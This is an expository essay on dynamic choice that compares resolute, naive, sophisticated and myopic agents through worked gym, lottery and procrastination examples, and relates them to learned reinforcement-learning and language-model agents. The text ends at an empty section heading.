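# Testing whether learned agents keep earlier plans or re-optimise at each step

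## Plans, later choices and agents that learn

An agent that acts over several steps can form a plan at the start and carry it out, or it can work out at each step what is best from there, giving the earlier plan no weight. Economists and philosophers have studied this difference in people since the 1950s as part of the study of dynamic choice. The same difference can exist among learned agents, which are systems that acquire their way of choosing actions through training. Examples include a neural network that has learned a game by trial and error and a language model that calls software tools in a loop. Both ways of choosing often lead to the same actions, so watching an agent succeed at a task usually reveals little about which one it uses.

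An agent's earlier plan can conflict with its later preference even when it has learned nothing new. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) introduces the problem with an agent that can buy a gym membership or go home. If it buys the membership, it can exercise or go home, and if it exercises, it then enjoys the benefit. At the start, buying the membership and exercising is the best course by the agent's own standard. Once it has bought the membership, exercise is immediate instead of one step away, and going home looks better by the same standard. Whether the agent exercises depends on how much weight it still gives the earlier plan.

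### Trees, policies and rewards

The standard way to draw such a problem is as a decision tree. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, a review of the economic literature, describes the usual form, in which squares mark points where the agent chooses, circles mark points where chance determines what happens next, and every branch ends in an outcome. The gym tree has a choice point at the entrance and another after the purchase. If the gym is shut one day in ten, a chance point goes between them, with a branch for each case. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, also distinguishes chance points, where the odds are known, as at a roulette wheel, from event points, where they are not, as in a horse race.

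In this literature, a plan has to cover every branch. If the gym might be shut, "buy, then exercise" is incomplete, and a complete plan would be "buy, exercise if the gym is open, go home if it is shut". An agent with this plan that goes home when it finds the gym shut has kept to its plan. It abandons the plan only if it does something the plan did not provide for.

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every situation the agent can meet. For example, "After buying, exercise nine times in ten" could be part of a policy. Skalse and Abate use a general definition in which a policy can depend on the whole history of states and actions so far, and they call it stationary if it depends only on the present state. A plan is then a policy for the remaining steps, chosen at an earlier step.

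An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. The gym episode ends when the agent goes home or enjoys the benefit. Each action brings a numerical reward: −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefit and 0 for going home.

### Discounting, and why it can turn a plan against itself

The rewards for the full course would add up to 13, and nobody would hesitate at the second step, if all rewards counted equally. The problem comes from discounting, which means giving later rewards less weight. Exponential discounting gives a reward $t$ steps away the weight $g^t$, where $g$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $g = 0.9$, a reward of 10 is worth 9 one step away and 8.1 two steps away.

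Hyperbolic discounting uses the weight $1/(1+kt)$ instead. With $k = 1$, a reward of 10 is worth 5 one step away and about 3.3 two steps away. Under the exponential rule, each further step of delay reduces the value by the same fraction. Under this hyperbolic rule, the first step removes half the value, the second a third of what is left, and the tenth only an eleventh, so a step of delay matters much more when it is close than when it is far off.

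The agent in the gym discounts hyperbolically with $k = 1$. Seen from the entrance, buying and then exercising is worth

$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1,$$

which beats the 0 for going home. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth

$$-16 + \frac{30}{2} = -1,$$

and going home wins. This is a preference reversal: the option that the agent ranked best for the later step changes when the step arrives, though nothing unforeseen has happened.

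Exponential weights cannot produce this reversal. The exercise and its benefit are together worth $g(-16 + 30g)$ from the entrance and $-16 + 30g$ on arrival. These values always have the same sign, so an agent that thinks the exercise worth doing at the entrance still thinks so on arrival. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved the general version for a consumer who spreads spending over time. If the weight on a future date depends on how far away it is, a consumer who keeps re-evaluating will confirm the original plan only if the discount rate is constant. Strotz called this the harmony case. The consumer then gives 1957 and 1958 the same relative weight in 1957 as in 1956, and so makes the same decision on the day as a year ahead.

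Impatience alone therefore does not make an agent abandon a plan. A very impatient exponential agent never joins the gym and never regrets that choice. Reversals can also favour the option that takes more effort. Under a rule that Skalse and Abate call bounded planning, an agent gives full weight to costs and benefits within a fixed number of steps and ignores later ones. At the entrance, an agent that looks one step beyond the present counts only the fee and the effort, so it ranks exercising below going home. Once the same agent is inside with a membership, the benefit is close enough to count, and exercising is worth 14.

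The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites psychological research suggesting that people and other animals often discount future rewards in a way that makes them switch from preferring a larger, later reward to preferring a smaller, earlier one as the earlier one draws near. Reinforcement learning ordinarily discounts future rewards exponentially, so the textbook agent doesn't show this particular kind of reversal.

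### How a learned agent picks its next action

In reinforcement learning, a training program lets a network act, scores the results with rewards, and adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns input into output) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the finished agent runs, those weights usually stay fixed. At each step, the network receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen, and assigns a probability to each available action. The program running the agent selects an action at random according to those probabilities, the environment changes in response, and the network receives a new observation.

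In the simplest design, nothing else passes from one step to the next. A recurrent network adds a memory state, a list of numbers that the network computes at each step and receives at the next step along with the new observation. Training, rather than the designer, determines what those numbers represent.

A language-model agent runs on a different loop. The model produces text a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the context, the text the model takes as input. This includes the instructions, the user's request, the model's earlier output and the results of earlier tool calls. When the model writes a request to run a tool, such as a web search or a command, the surrounding software runs it, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The model then chooses the next tool call based on the whole context, including any old plan. In practice the software saves intermediate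 results from earlier passes to avoid recomputing them, but those results derive from the same text.

A plan made at step one can affect the choice at step two only if some record of it lasts until then. In a recurrent network, the memory state can hold that record. After the purchase, some of the numbers in that state might encode "on the way to exercise", and the next action might depend on them. Or they might encode only that a purchase took place, and the network would work out what to do next at step two.

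A language-model agent can most obviously carry a plan forward as written text. Many such agents write a list of steps before they begin, either in the context or in a file that they read back later. People can read the list too, but its presence does not show whether later choices depend on it. A model might choose the same actions from the user's request and the latest tool result alone. It might also decide on a course without writing it down, then reach the same decision at the next call because the same text leads to the same conclusion. The software can also remove a plan. Some agent programs drop the model's earlier reasoning between calls, or replace a long history with a summary, in which case only what the summary keeps of that history can affect later choices.

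Commitment to a plan can also be stored in the weights, though this is less obvious. Suppose a network with no memory is trained to maximise its total reward over the gym episode, as valued from the entrance. It may well learn to exercise whenever it is inside with a membership. It neither forms nor recalls a plan during the episode, but its behaviour looks exactly like that of an agent that sticks to an earlier plan.

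This has limits. Suppose some episodes begin inside, with the membership already paid. An agent that starts there should go home, because by its preferences at the start, exercising is worth −1 and going home 0. An agent that came in through the entrance should exercise, because by its preferences at the entrance that was worth it. The state is the same in both cases, so a network with no memory cannot do both unless its observation includes something like a step counter. Skalse and Abate prove that in some environments, no policy that depends only on the current state can always carry out the plan that was best at the start.

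Finally, the agent may not store a plan at all. A simple chess program that searches from the current position before every move computes a long line of best play, makes the first move and discards the rest. It will often find the same line again on its next turn because the position still favours it, so to an onlooker it would seem to be keeping to a plan.

### Dynamic consistency

Economists call an agent dynamically consistent if each of its later choices agrees with the plan it adopted, leaving aside new information and slips. Strotz asked whether a consumer who picks the best path of consumption as judged today would follow it if free to reconsider, and found that in general they would not. He used this to explain spendthrifts, and also people who pay to restrict their own later choices, for instance by joining savings clubs with poor returns. In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond posed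 the problem without consumption or discount rates, using an example that Lotito retells. A person would most like to take a drug for a while and then stop, would next prefer never to start, and would least like to become an addict. Once he has started, addiction makes him prefer continuing to stopping. The plan that looked best therefore leads to the outcome he liked least, and he might never have started if he had foreseen the change.

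Tastes do not even have to change, because attitudes to risk can have the same effect. Suppose an agent has an 11% chance of reaching a point where it must choose between a sure million dollars and a gamble with ten chances in eleven of 5 million and one of nothing. In one version the other 89% also pays a million; in another it pays nothing. The choices that people typically make between the equivalent one-off lotteries amount to planning on the sure million in the first version and on the gamble in the second. But on arrival the 89% is out of the picture and the options ahead are identical, so an agent that looks only ahead has to break one of the two plans. Hammond counts this against the preferences. His 2022 paper shows that if behaviour in every finite decision tree is to avoid predictably regrettable consequences, the underlying preferences must satisfy the independence axiom, which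 forbids that pair of choices: mixing two options with the same third one may not change how they rank. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended the agent instead. McClennen (1990), in *Connections*, a chapter of his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, describes the book's case for resolute choice, in which the agent carries out the plan it began with, as a practical answer for agents whose preferences do not fit expected-utility theory. (The literature contrasts resolute choosers with two other types: sophisticated ones, who foresee their own later choices and plan around them, and naive ones, who do not, and whom some authors call myopic.)

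### What depends on the answer

Hammond and McClennen argued about what a rational agent ought to do. For a learned agent, we can ask how it actually chooses, because training has produced some way of choosing, whether or not anyone would defend it as rational.

Whether an agent keeps its earlier plan or re-optimises affects how well the plan predicts its conduct. A supervisor can soundly approve a language-model agent's conduct by reading its written plan only if the plan still describes what the agent does at step twenty. Strotz wrote that all we know about the path his consumer judges best today is that "this is the curve he will start to follow". Agreement between plan and action over the first few steps is therefore weak evidence that an agent will keep its plan, because an agent that re-optimises also begins with the first step of the plan it currently prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia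 of Philosophy describes a worker who always plans to save for retirement but, each time she has a chance to save, prefers one more small indulgence first. Her plans are sincere, but a forecast of her savings based on them would be wrong every month.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Someone who expects an agent to reconsider at each step and drop a plan that no longer looks worthwhile will be surprised by one that continues because it settled on the plan earlier.

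The answer also affects the strength of a long-standing argument in philosophy and economics that an agent whose preferences break the standard axioms can be exploited. One example is a money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive but together bring a sure loss. According to *Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation" Arguments Justify the Standard Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?*, McClennen identified and questioned two hidden premises in such arguments. Plan reduction is the premise that an agent values a plan only by its possible outcomes and their odds. Separability is the premise that an agent at a choice point chooses as if the decision tree began there, which is false of an agent that sticks to its plans. If such an agent foresaw the trades and planned to stop before the loss, it can decline the last trade even though that trade, taken by itself, looks like an improvement.

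## Resolute, naive, sophisticated and myopic agents

A resolute agent carries out the plan that was best by the preferences it held at the start, even if it would now rank the options differently. For example, it refuses the last trade of a money pump because it planned to stop there. A naive agent works out the best plan again at each step, takes the first action and wrongly assumes that it will carry out the rest. A sophisticated agent also decides again at each step, but it correctly predicts its own later choices, so it considers only plans that it would complete. A myopic agent compares the immediate rewards of its options and does not plan later steps.

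Some authors call naive agents myopic, but the two types make different mistakes. A naive agent may look ahead to the end of the decision tree and mispredict only its own later choices. A myopic agent looks only at the present step, so it doesn't predict its later choices.

### The formal definitions

Skalse and Abate define the resolute, naive and sophisticated types with what amounts to a clock for discounting. Let $d(t)$ be the weight on a reward $t$ steps away. A history $\xi$ is the sequence of states and actions so far, and $|\xi|$ is the number of steps the agent has taken. The value of following a policy $\pi$ after that history, with the clock at $n$, is

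$$V^{\pi,n}(\xi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} d(t+n)\, R_t\Big],$$

where $R_t$ is the reward $t$ steps after the present one and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance. With $n = 0$, the agent measures every delay from the present. With $n = |\xi|$, it measures every delay from the start of the episode, so a reward at step two keeps the weight $d(2)$ even after the agent has reached step one. The definitions are then as follows:

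- A policy $\pi$ is resolute if, after every history $\xi$, no other policy has a higher value with the clock at $|\xi|$.
- A policy is naive if each action it takes after a history $\xi$ is one that some best policy would take there, where "best" means having the highest value with the clock at 0.
- A policy $\pi$ is sophisticated if each action it takes has the highest value with the clock at 0, on the assumption that the agent follows $\pi$ itself from then on.

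The definition of sophistication is circular, because $\pi$ appears in the condition that $\pi$ must satisfy. If every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, one can resolve this by working backwards. The last choice depends on no later choice, so one settles it first, then uses the result to settle the choice before it, and so on back to the start.

Skalse and Abate do not separately define a myopic policy, but their bounded-planning rule produces one if the agent gives full weight to the present reward and none to later rewards. With those weights, naive and sophisticated agents both take the largest immediate reward. Their later choices do not affect the weighted sum of rewards, so it makes no difference whether they predict those choices correctly.

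For resolute and naive agents, the paper also gives each action a score. A policy belongs to the type exactly when it always takes an action with the highest score. In state $s$, $t$ steps after the start, with $S'$ as the next state, the scores for action $a$ are

$$Q^{\mathrm{R}}(s,t,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[d(t)\,R(s,a,S') + \max_{\pi} V^{\pi,t+1}(S')\big],$$

$$Q^{\mathrm{N}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S') + \max_{\pi} V^{\pi,1}(S')\big].$$

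The naive score is the resolute score with the clock set back to zero. (The printed formula for $Q^{\mathrm{R}}$ omits the factor $d(t)$. Without it, exercising in the gym example would score −6 and a resolute agent would go home, which contradicts the paper's own account of the example, so the factor must belong there.)

### The gym example worked through

The rewards are again −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefit and 0 for going home, with weights $1/(1+t)$. At the entrance, resolute and naive agents make the same calculation. The best plan after buying is to exercise and enjoy the benefit, which is worth $-16/2 + 30/3 = 2$ when weighted from the entrance. Buying therefore has a total value of $-1 + 2 = 1$, and both agents buy.

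The resolute and naive agents choose differently once they are inside. The resolute agent's clock reads 1, so exercising still scores $-16/2 + 30/3 = 2$, and it exercises. The naive agent's clock has reset to 0, so exercising scores only −1, and it goes home.

A sophisticated agent considers the second choice first and works out that, once inside, it would go home, because −1 is less than 0. It would then have paid the membership fee for nothing, so it goes home at once. A myopic agent also goes home at once, but only because −1 is less than 0 at the entrance. It would do the same even if the benefit were 3,000.

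| Type | Score for buying, at the entrance | Score for exercising, once inside | What the agent does | Worth of that course from the entrance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 1 | 2 | Buys and exercises | 1 |
| Naive | 1 | −1 | Buys and goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | −1 | −1 | Goes home at once | 0 |
| Myopic | −1 | −16 | Goes home at once | 0 |

The naive agent ends up taking the one course of action it ranked below doing nothing. By contrast, Skalse and Abate prove that under exponential discounting, the same policies count as resolute, naive and sophisticated.

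A resolute agent in this formal sense needs the original weights and a count of the steps since the start, but it does not have to remember a plan. The count can change its choice, as in another example from Skalse and Abate, where an agent can take a reward of 2 now or 3 one step later. If the episode begins at that choice, the options are worth 2 and 1.5, so a resolute agent takes the 2. If it reaches the choice after two steps, they are worth 2/3 and 3/4, so it waits for the 3. Naive and sophisticated agents take the 2 in both cases.

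Sophistication can also allow more than one policy. Suppose the benefit of exercise is 32 instead of 30. Once inside, exercising is worth $-16 + 32/2 = 0$, the same as going home. A policy that exercises once inside should buy the membership, because the full course is worth about 1.67 from the entrance, while a policy that goes home once inside should not. Both are sophisticated, because each is best given its own later choice. An agent that follows each policy half the time is not sophisticated, because its even chance of exercising once inside makes buying worth about 0.33, yet it still goes home from the entrance half the time. Skalse and Abate prove that such cases exist, and they single out one standard sophisticated policy by having the agent choose evenly between tied actions.

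### Resolute does not mean unbiased

An example in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) gives a different picture from the gym example, where resoluteness looks like self-control and sophistication like giving up. An agent has to finish a task by Saturday, and the cost rises with each day of delay. The agent multiplies any cost due today by a fixed factor, which is how economists commonly model a bias towards the present. Suppose the costs are 1 on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday, and the factor is 2.

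On Thursday, the perceived cost of working is 2 that day, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday, so the naive agent waits for Friday. On Friday, the perceived cost of working that day is 3, compared with 2.25 on Saturday, so it waits again. The sophisticated agent foresees on Thursday that it would put the task off on Friday. It therefore compares 2 for working on Thursday with 2.25 for Saturday, and works on Thursday, as an agent with no bias would.

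Kleinberg and his co-authors do not consider a resolute agent, but its behaviour follows from the definition. The plan that looked best on Thursday was to work on Friday, so it works on Friday and ends up worse off than it had to be, because a resolute agent keeps whatever bias it had when it made the plan.

Correctly predicting its own future choices can help or hurt an agent, depending on whether it is minimising costs or collecting rewards. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated agent's cost is at most the bias factor times the lowest possible cost, while a naive agent's cost can exceed the lowest possible by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. When the agents collect rewards instead, the naive agent always gets at least a fixed fraction of the best possible total, but the sophisticated agent may get only a tiny fraction.

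### A sophisticated agent also follows its plan

A sophisticated agent re-optimises at each step and still keeps its earlier plans. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) treats the agent at each time as a separate player in a game, and a consistent plan as one from which no player wants to deviate. The agent keeps to its plan because it rejects in advance any plan that it would later abandon. So if an agent announces a plan and carries it out in a problem where its preferences reverse, this is evidence that it is not naive, but it could be sophisticated rather than resolute.

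Lotito sets out the conditions that McClennen used to sort these types of agent. A naive agent violates dynamic consistency. A resolute agent violates separability, which requires an agent to choose at each point as if the decision tree began there. A sophisticated agent satisfies both conditions but violates a third, which requires it to judge a plan in the same way whether it must carry the plan out step by step or can fix every step with a single choice at the start.

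In the gym example, the single choice could be whether to sign a contract at the entrance that makes the agent exercise once it has bought the membership. A sophisticated agent would sign, and would even pay a little for the contract, because the full course is worth 1 and without the contract it would go home. This is why people who use commitment devices look sophisticated. A resolute agent would not pay for the contract, because it would exercise anyway. Nor would a naive agent, because it wrongly believes that it would exercise anyway.

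The same pattern appears when attitudes to risk cause the reversal. In one of McClennen's examples, which Lotito retells, the agent can enter a lottery with a 34% chance of reaching a choice between \$2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays \$2,500 with probability 33/34 and otherwise nothing. If it declines the lottery, it gets a 34% chance of \$2,401 and \$1 otherwise. The agent would take the \$2,400 if offered the choice directly. From the start, however, it prefers a 33% chance of \$2,500 to a 34% chance of \$2,400, so its best plan is to enter and gamble. It also prefers this plan to declining the lottery.

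A naive agent enters, intending to gamble, and then takes the \$2,400 if it reaches the choice. It ends up one dollar worse off than if it had taken the alternative, whatever happens. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the alternative. A resolute agent enters and gambles.

### Fixed sequences, conditional plans and habits

Some agents that are not resolute also persist with a course of action. The simplest runs a fixed sequence of actions, such as "buy, exercise", regardless of what happens along the way. A resolute agent instead follows a conditional plan, like the one that covered the gym being shut.

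Suppose the effort of exercising depends on how crowded the gym is, and the agent learns how much effort is needed only once it is inside. The benefit is still 30. Exercising is worthwhile by the weights that applied at the entrance if half the effort is less than 10, so the best plan at the start is "exercise if the effort is below 20, otherwise go home". Exercising is worthwhile by the weights that apply inside only if the effort is below 15. At an effort of 12, every agent that looks beyond the present step exercises. At 17, the resolute agent exercises and an agent that re-optimises goes home. At 25, the resolute agent also goes home, and only the agent with the fixed sequence exercises.

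Real plans rarely cover every situation. If nobody had considered crowding when planning, "buy, then exercise" would contain no instruction for an effort of 25. The formal definition avoids this gap because a policy covers every possible history. An agent with an incomplete plan can still be resolute if it fills the gap using the preferences it held at the start, so departing from a plan's wording doesn't settle which type the agent is.

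Habit is another source of persistence. A habitual agent repeats an action in a familiar situation because the action was rewarded there before, whatever it planned this time. An agent that always exercises after passing the turnstile therefore looks resolute when it had planned to exercise. If it had instead planned to buy a membership for a friend and go home, a resolute agent would go home, but a habitual one might exercise anyway. Habit can also make an agent exercise when it starts inside the gym and never planned to.

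### Two accounts of what McClennen meant

McClennen's descriptions of resolute choice support two accounts of what happens when the agent reaches the point where its preference has changed. According to Lotito's review, a resolute agent treats its evaluation at the start as "dispositive of evaluation in the future" and intentionally chooses against its current preference. Taken literally, this makes resoluteness an ability, like willpower. On this reading, the agent inside the gym prefers to go home, but an inner commitment overrides that preference.

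The same review also says that a resolute agent ranks the options at a point within a tree differently than it would if a new tree began there. This suggests that the agent has no contrary preference to override. Its present preference already takes into account the plan that brought it there, so it ranks exercising first. The economist Mark Machina proposed a model of this kind in 1989, and Lotito regards it as substantially equivalent to resolute choice. In the lottery example, the agent that reaches the choice has escaped a 66% chance of getting nothing. For Machina, that risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but it can still affect how the agent ranks the remaining options.

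I would expect these accounts to come apart in some agents.

 

An agent might be able to bind itself to a plan yet rank options only by what lies ahead. Another might never commit to anything but still care about how it reached its present position, like a walker who wants to reach the summit because of how far she has already climbed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Bratman once held that rationality can require acting against a current preference, but now suggests there may instead be rational pressure to change the preference.

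The definition in Skalse and Abate fits both accounts because it concerns only which actions the agent takes. Observing choices in the gym could not distinguish the accounts, but a sincere report from the agent of which option it now ranks higher might.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* suggests that such disputes may depend on how one reads a decision tree. In its example, Ulysses wants to hear the sirens and then sail home, but expects their song to make him want to stay. If he can settle beforehand that he will sail on, the later point in the tree is not really a choice, and "sail on regardless" is one of his options at the start. If he cannot, that plan was never available, and he is better off having his crew tie him to the mast.

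### The charge of irrationality

Many philosophers would call a resolute agent irrational if it acts against its present preference. The 2017 chapter *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* examines this charge with a simple case.

*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) describes a person on a coffee break who prefers watching one episode of a television series to watching none, and none to two. After one episode, she temporarily prefers two to one, and one to none. Later her original ranking returns. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that after one episode she would watch a second, so she watches nothing, although at every moment she prefers one episode to none.

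The main argument for resoluteness is that it would have given her something she always preferred to what she got. The objection is that when she decides about the second episode, she wants to watch it. On this view, an action is rational if it serves the preferences the agent has when she acts, and a preference she no longer holds gives her no reason to act.

The philosopher David Gauthier replied that we should judge whole decision procedures, and call an action rational if the best one recommends it. His procedure has the agent compare keeping a resolution with never having made one. After one episode, the viewer can see that she would have watched nothing without a resolution. She still prefers one episode to none, so she should stop. The 2017 chapter objects that Gauthier needs a fixed standard for "best". He has one in his original example, where two farmers gain by helping each other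 with the harvest and neither changes his preferences. But the viewer's preferences change, and by the ones she has after the first episode, the best procedure lets her watch the second.

McClennen's reply treats an agent's earlier and later selves as partners. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) quotes his idea of a "cooperative arrangement" between the present self and later ones. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains that the plan must be defensible both when the agent makes it and when the agent acts on it. Lotito states in *Resolute Choice in interaction* that an agent can therefore be expected to act resolutely if failing to do so would leave both its earlier and its later self worse off.

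The viewer meets this condition, but the agent in the gym does not. Once inside, it values exercising at −1 and never having bought the membership at 0, so its later self gains nothing from the arrangement, and Gauthier's comparison would also release it from the resolution. The formal definition of a resolute policy therefore covers cases that these defences of resoluteness do not. Cooperation is hard to justify even where both selves gain, because by the time the later self chooses, the earlier one has already done its part and cannot withdraw it. The 2017 chapter concludes that no plausible account of such cooperation succeeds as long as present preferences set the standard. If the standard is something more stable, such as what the viewer really values, resisting the second episode may be rational without any appeal to procedures or partners.

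According to Bermúdez (2010), the problem is that resolute choice looks compelling when one surveys the whole sequence, but the agent has to act from a particular point within it. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* raises doubts about whether resolute choice is psychologically feasible. Those doubts apply to people but not to a program, which can carry out a resolute policy by storing the original weights and counting its steps, whether or not the policy is rational.

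Defenders of resolute choice also accept a conclusion that many people find hard to believe. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. By the afternoon the money is either in your account or not, so drinking gains you nothing. Gauthier and McClennen hold that if you did well to adopt the plan, rationality requires you to drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics count this against their view.

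### Updateless choice

Updateless choice also judges policies instead of single actions. An updateless agent identifies the policy that was best before it received any news, then takes the action that policy assigns to what it has observed. It uses the news to choose an action, as an agent with a conditional plan does, but not to rank the policies again.

Usually this makes no difference to an agent that maximises expected utility. If what it does in one branch of the tree has no effect on the others, the policy that was best in advance already contains the best action for each branch. The difference appears when the branches are linked. In a puzzle known as counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for \$100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent \$10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid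 after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10{,}000 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 = 4{,}950$$

dollars. After tails, paying simply loses \$100. A sophisticated agent refuses at that point, and because it foresees this, it would gladly bind itself to pay before the toss. An updateless agent pays.

A resolute agent that knew the rules before the toss also pays, because paying was part of its best plan. If it first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, it has no earlier plan to keep, so resoluteness gives it no reason to pay. An updateless agent still pays in that case, because it judges policies by how good they would have looked before the toss, even if it didn't know about the game then.

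The gym example also separates the two ideas. The agent learns nothing between the entrance and the choice inside, and its preference changes only because time has passed. Ignoring new information therefore does not restore the old discount weights. An updateless agent that restarts its discounting at each step would still go home after buying the membership. It would exercise only if it also kept the preferences it had at the entrance.

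## When behaviour can tell the types apart

In many ordinary tasks, no amount of watching can separate a resolute agent from a naive or a sophisticated one, because the three types coincide under exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate prove this for agents that maximise expected reward, and show that the policies in question are the ones that are optimal in the usual sense. Part of the proof is a line of algebra. Under exponential discounting, starting the clock at $n$ instead of 0 multiplies the weight on every later reward by $g^n$, so

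$$V^{\pi,n}(\xi) = g^n\, V^{\pi,0}(\xi).$$

Under exponential discounting, the values of all the options shrink by the same factor as the clock runs, so the options keep their order. A naive agent, which resets its clock at each step, therefore favours the same actions as a resolute agent, which lets the clock run. A sophisticated agent follows a policy that it cannot improve by changing only its present action, given what it will do afterwards. With exponential discounting, a policy with that property at every point is optimal among all policies, because if a better one existed, changing some single action would also be an improvement.

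When two plans tie, an agent of any of these types may take either, so a switch between equally good plans is not a sign of re-optimising. The theorem doesn't cover myopic agents, which ordinary tasks can distinguish from the other types. With $g = 0.9$, joining the gym and exercising is worth $-1 - 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9$ from the entrance, so an exponential agent of any other type joins, while a myopic agent goes home. A test needs a preference reversal to separate the other three types.

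### Two sources of reversal

One source of reversals is the discount function. Every non-exponential function produces a reversal in some task, but not in every task. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example with a task that takes at most two days. Suppose the work takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday or 1.5 on Friday, the deadline, and the agent doubles the weight of any effort due today. On Thursday it compares 2 with 1.5 and waits, whatever its type. On Friday it would prefer to wait again, but it has no choice left, so all types behave the same way.

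An agent's treatment of probabilities can also produce a reversal, without any discounting. Suppose an agent has a 25% chance of reaching a choice between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. If it does not reach the choice, it gets nothing. An agent that maximises expected reward prefers the gamble at both points: 800 against 750 from the start, and 3,200 against 3,000 on arrival. But there are many other theories of choice under risk. Starmer (2000), in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, put the number of alternatives to expected utility well into double figures. In one of the best known, the agent replaces each probability $p$ with a decision weight. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed the formula

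$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}},$$

and estimated $\gamma$ at 0.61 for gains. With this exponent, small probabilities count for more than their size and large ones for less, while certainty keeps its full weight of 1.

From the start, the plan to take the sure sum offers a 25% chance of 3,000, and the plan to gamble offers a 20% chance of 4,000, since 80% of 25% is 20%. The weights are $w(0.25) \approx 0.291$ and $w(0.20) \approx 0.261$. If the agent values money in proportion to its amount, the plan to gamble is worth about 1,043 and the plan to take the sure sum about 872. On arrival, the 3,000 is certain and has weight 1, while the gamble has weight $w(0.80) \approx 0.607$ and is worth about 2,430. The agent now prefers the sure sum, although it has learned nothing unforeseen.

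The definitions of the types still apply if this weighted value replaces expected reward. A resolute agent gambles, because that was its best plan. A naive agent plans to gamble but then takes the 3,000. A sophisticated agent takes the 3,000, as it expected to, and a myopic agent takes it because it looks better at that step. This tree therefore distinguishes only the resolute agent, because there is no earlier decision where foresight could make the other three act differently from each other.

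An extra offer at the start separates the sophisticated agent from the other two. Before the draw, the agent can exchange the whole arrangement for a 20% chance of 3,900, with no choice to make later. This gamble is worth about 1,017. The resolute and naive agents decline because each expects to carry out a plan worth 1,043. The sophisticated agent accepts because it knows it would otherwise follow the plan worth 872. In effect, it gives up 100 of the prize to fix the gamble in advance.

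This analysis assumes that the agent multiplies the probabilities along each branch before weighting them. It might instead value the later choice first and then weight the 25% chance of reaching it. The gamble would then be worth $0.291 \times 2{,}430 \approx 706$ from the start, less than the 872 for the sure 3,000, so the agent would plan to take the 3,000 and then do so, with no reversal. An observer who sees only that choice cannot tell whether the agent kept a plan to take the 3,000 or dropped a plan to gamble.

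### A gym contract that separates all four types

In the gym example, buying the membership and then going home identifies a naive agent, but the sophisticated and myopic agents both go home at once. Putting a price on the binding contract to exercise separates them. Suppose the gym offers it alongside the ordinary membership, for 1.5 at the start instead of 1. With the weights $1/(1+t)$, the contract is worth

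$$-1.5 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 0.5$$

from the entrance. The scores at the entrance are now as follows:

| Type | Contract | Ordinary membership | Going home | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Buys the ordinary membership and exercises |
| Naive | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Buys the ordinary membership and goes home |
| Sophisticated | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | Signs the contract and exercises |
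| Myopic | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | Goes home at once |

Each type behaves differently at any contract price between 1 and 2. Below 1, the resolute and naive agents would also sign, because the contract would be the cheaper way to do what they expect to do anyway. Above 2, the sophisticated agent would go home instead of signing.

The observer has to see both decisions, because the resolute and naive agents behave the same way until they are inside, and a record only of who exercised would not separate the resolute agent from the sophisticated one.

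Economists give special weight to choices like signing the contract. In *Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023) point out that an abandoned plan never shows up in choices, so researchers look for "smoking guns", such as people giving something up to restrict their own later actions.

An agent's route can provide similar evidence without any contract. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) simulate agents that walk through a grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. A naive agent sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest path, passes a doughnut shop and stops there. If it had wanted a doughnut from the outset, it would have gone to another branch closer to where it started. A sophisticated agent with the same tastes takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

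An agent may also restrict its own choices for reasons other than foresight about a present bias. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, study an agent that must complete one task by a deadline, when the net benefit of doing it varies randomly from day to day. If every day's benefit is drawn from the same distribution, an agent with the standard form of present bias never wants an earlier deadline, even if it knows about its bias. Earlier researchers had used self-imposed deadlines to identify students who knew that they procrastinated. Heidhues and Strack's result implies that those students either had some other kind of preference or expected their circumstances to change.

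### Other rewards that fit the same choices

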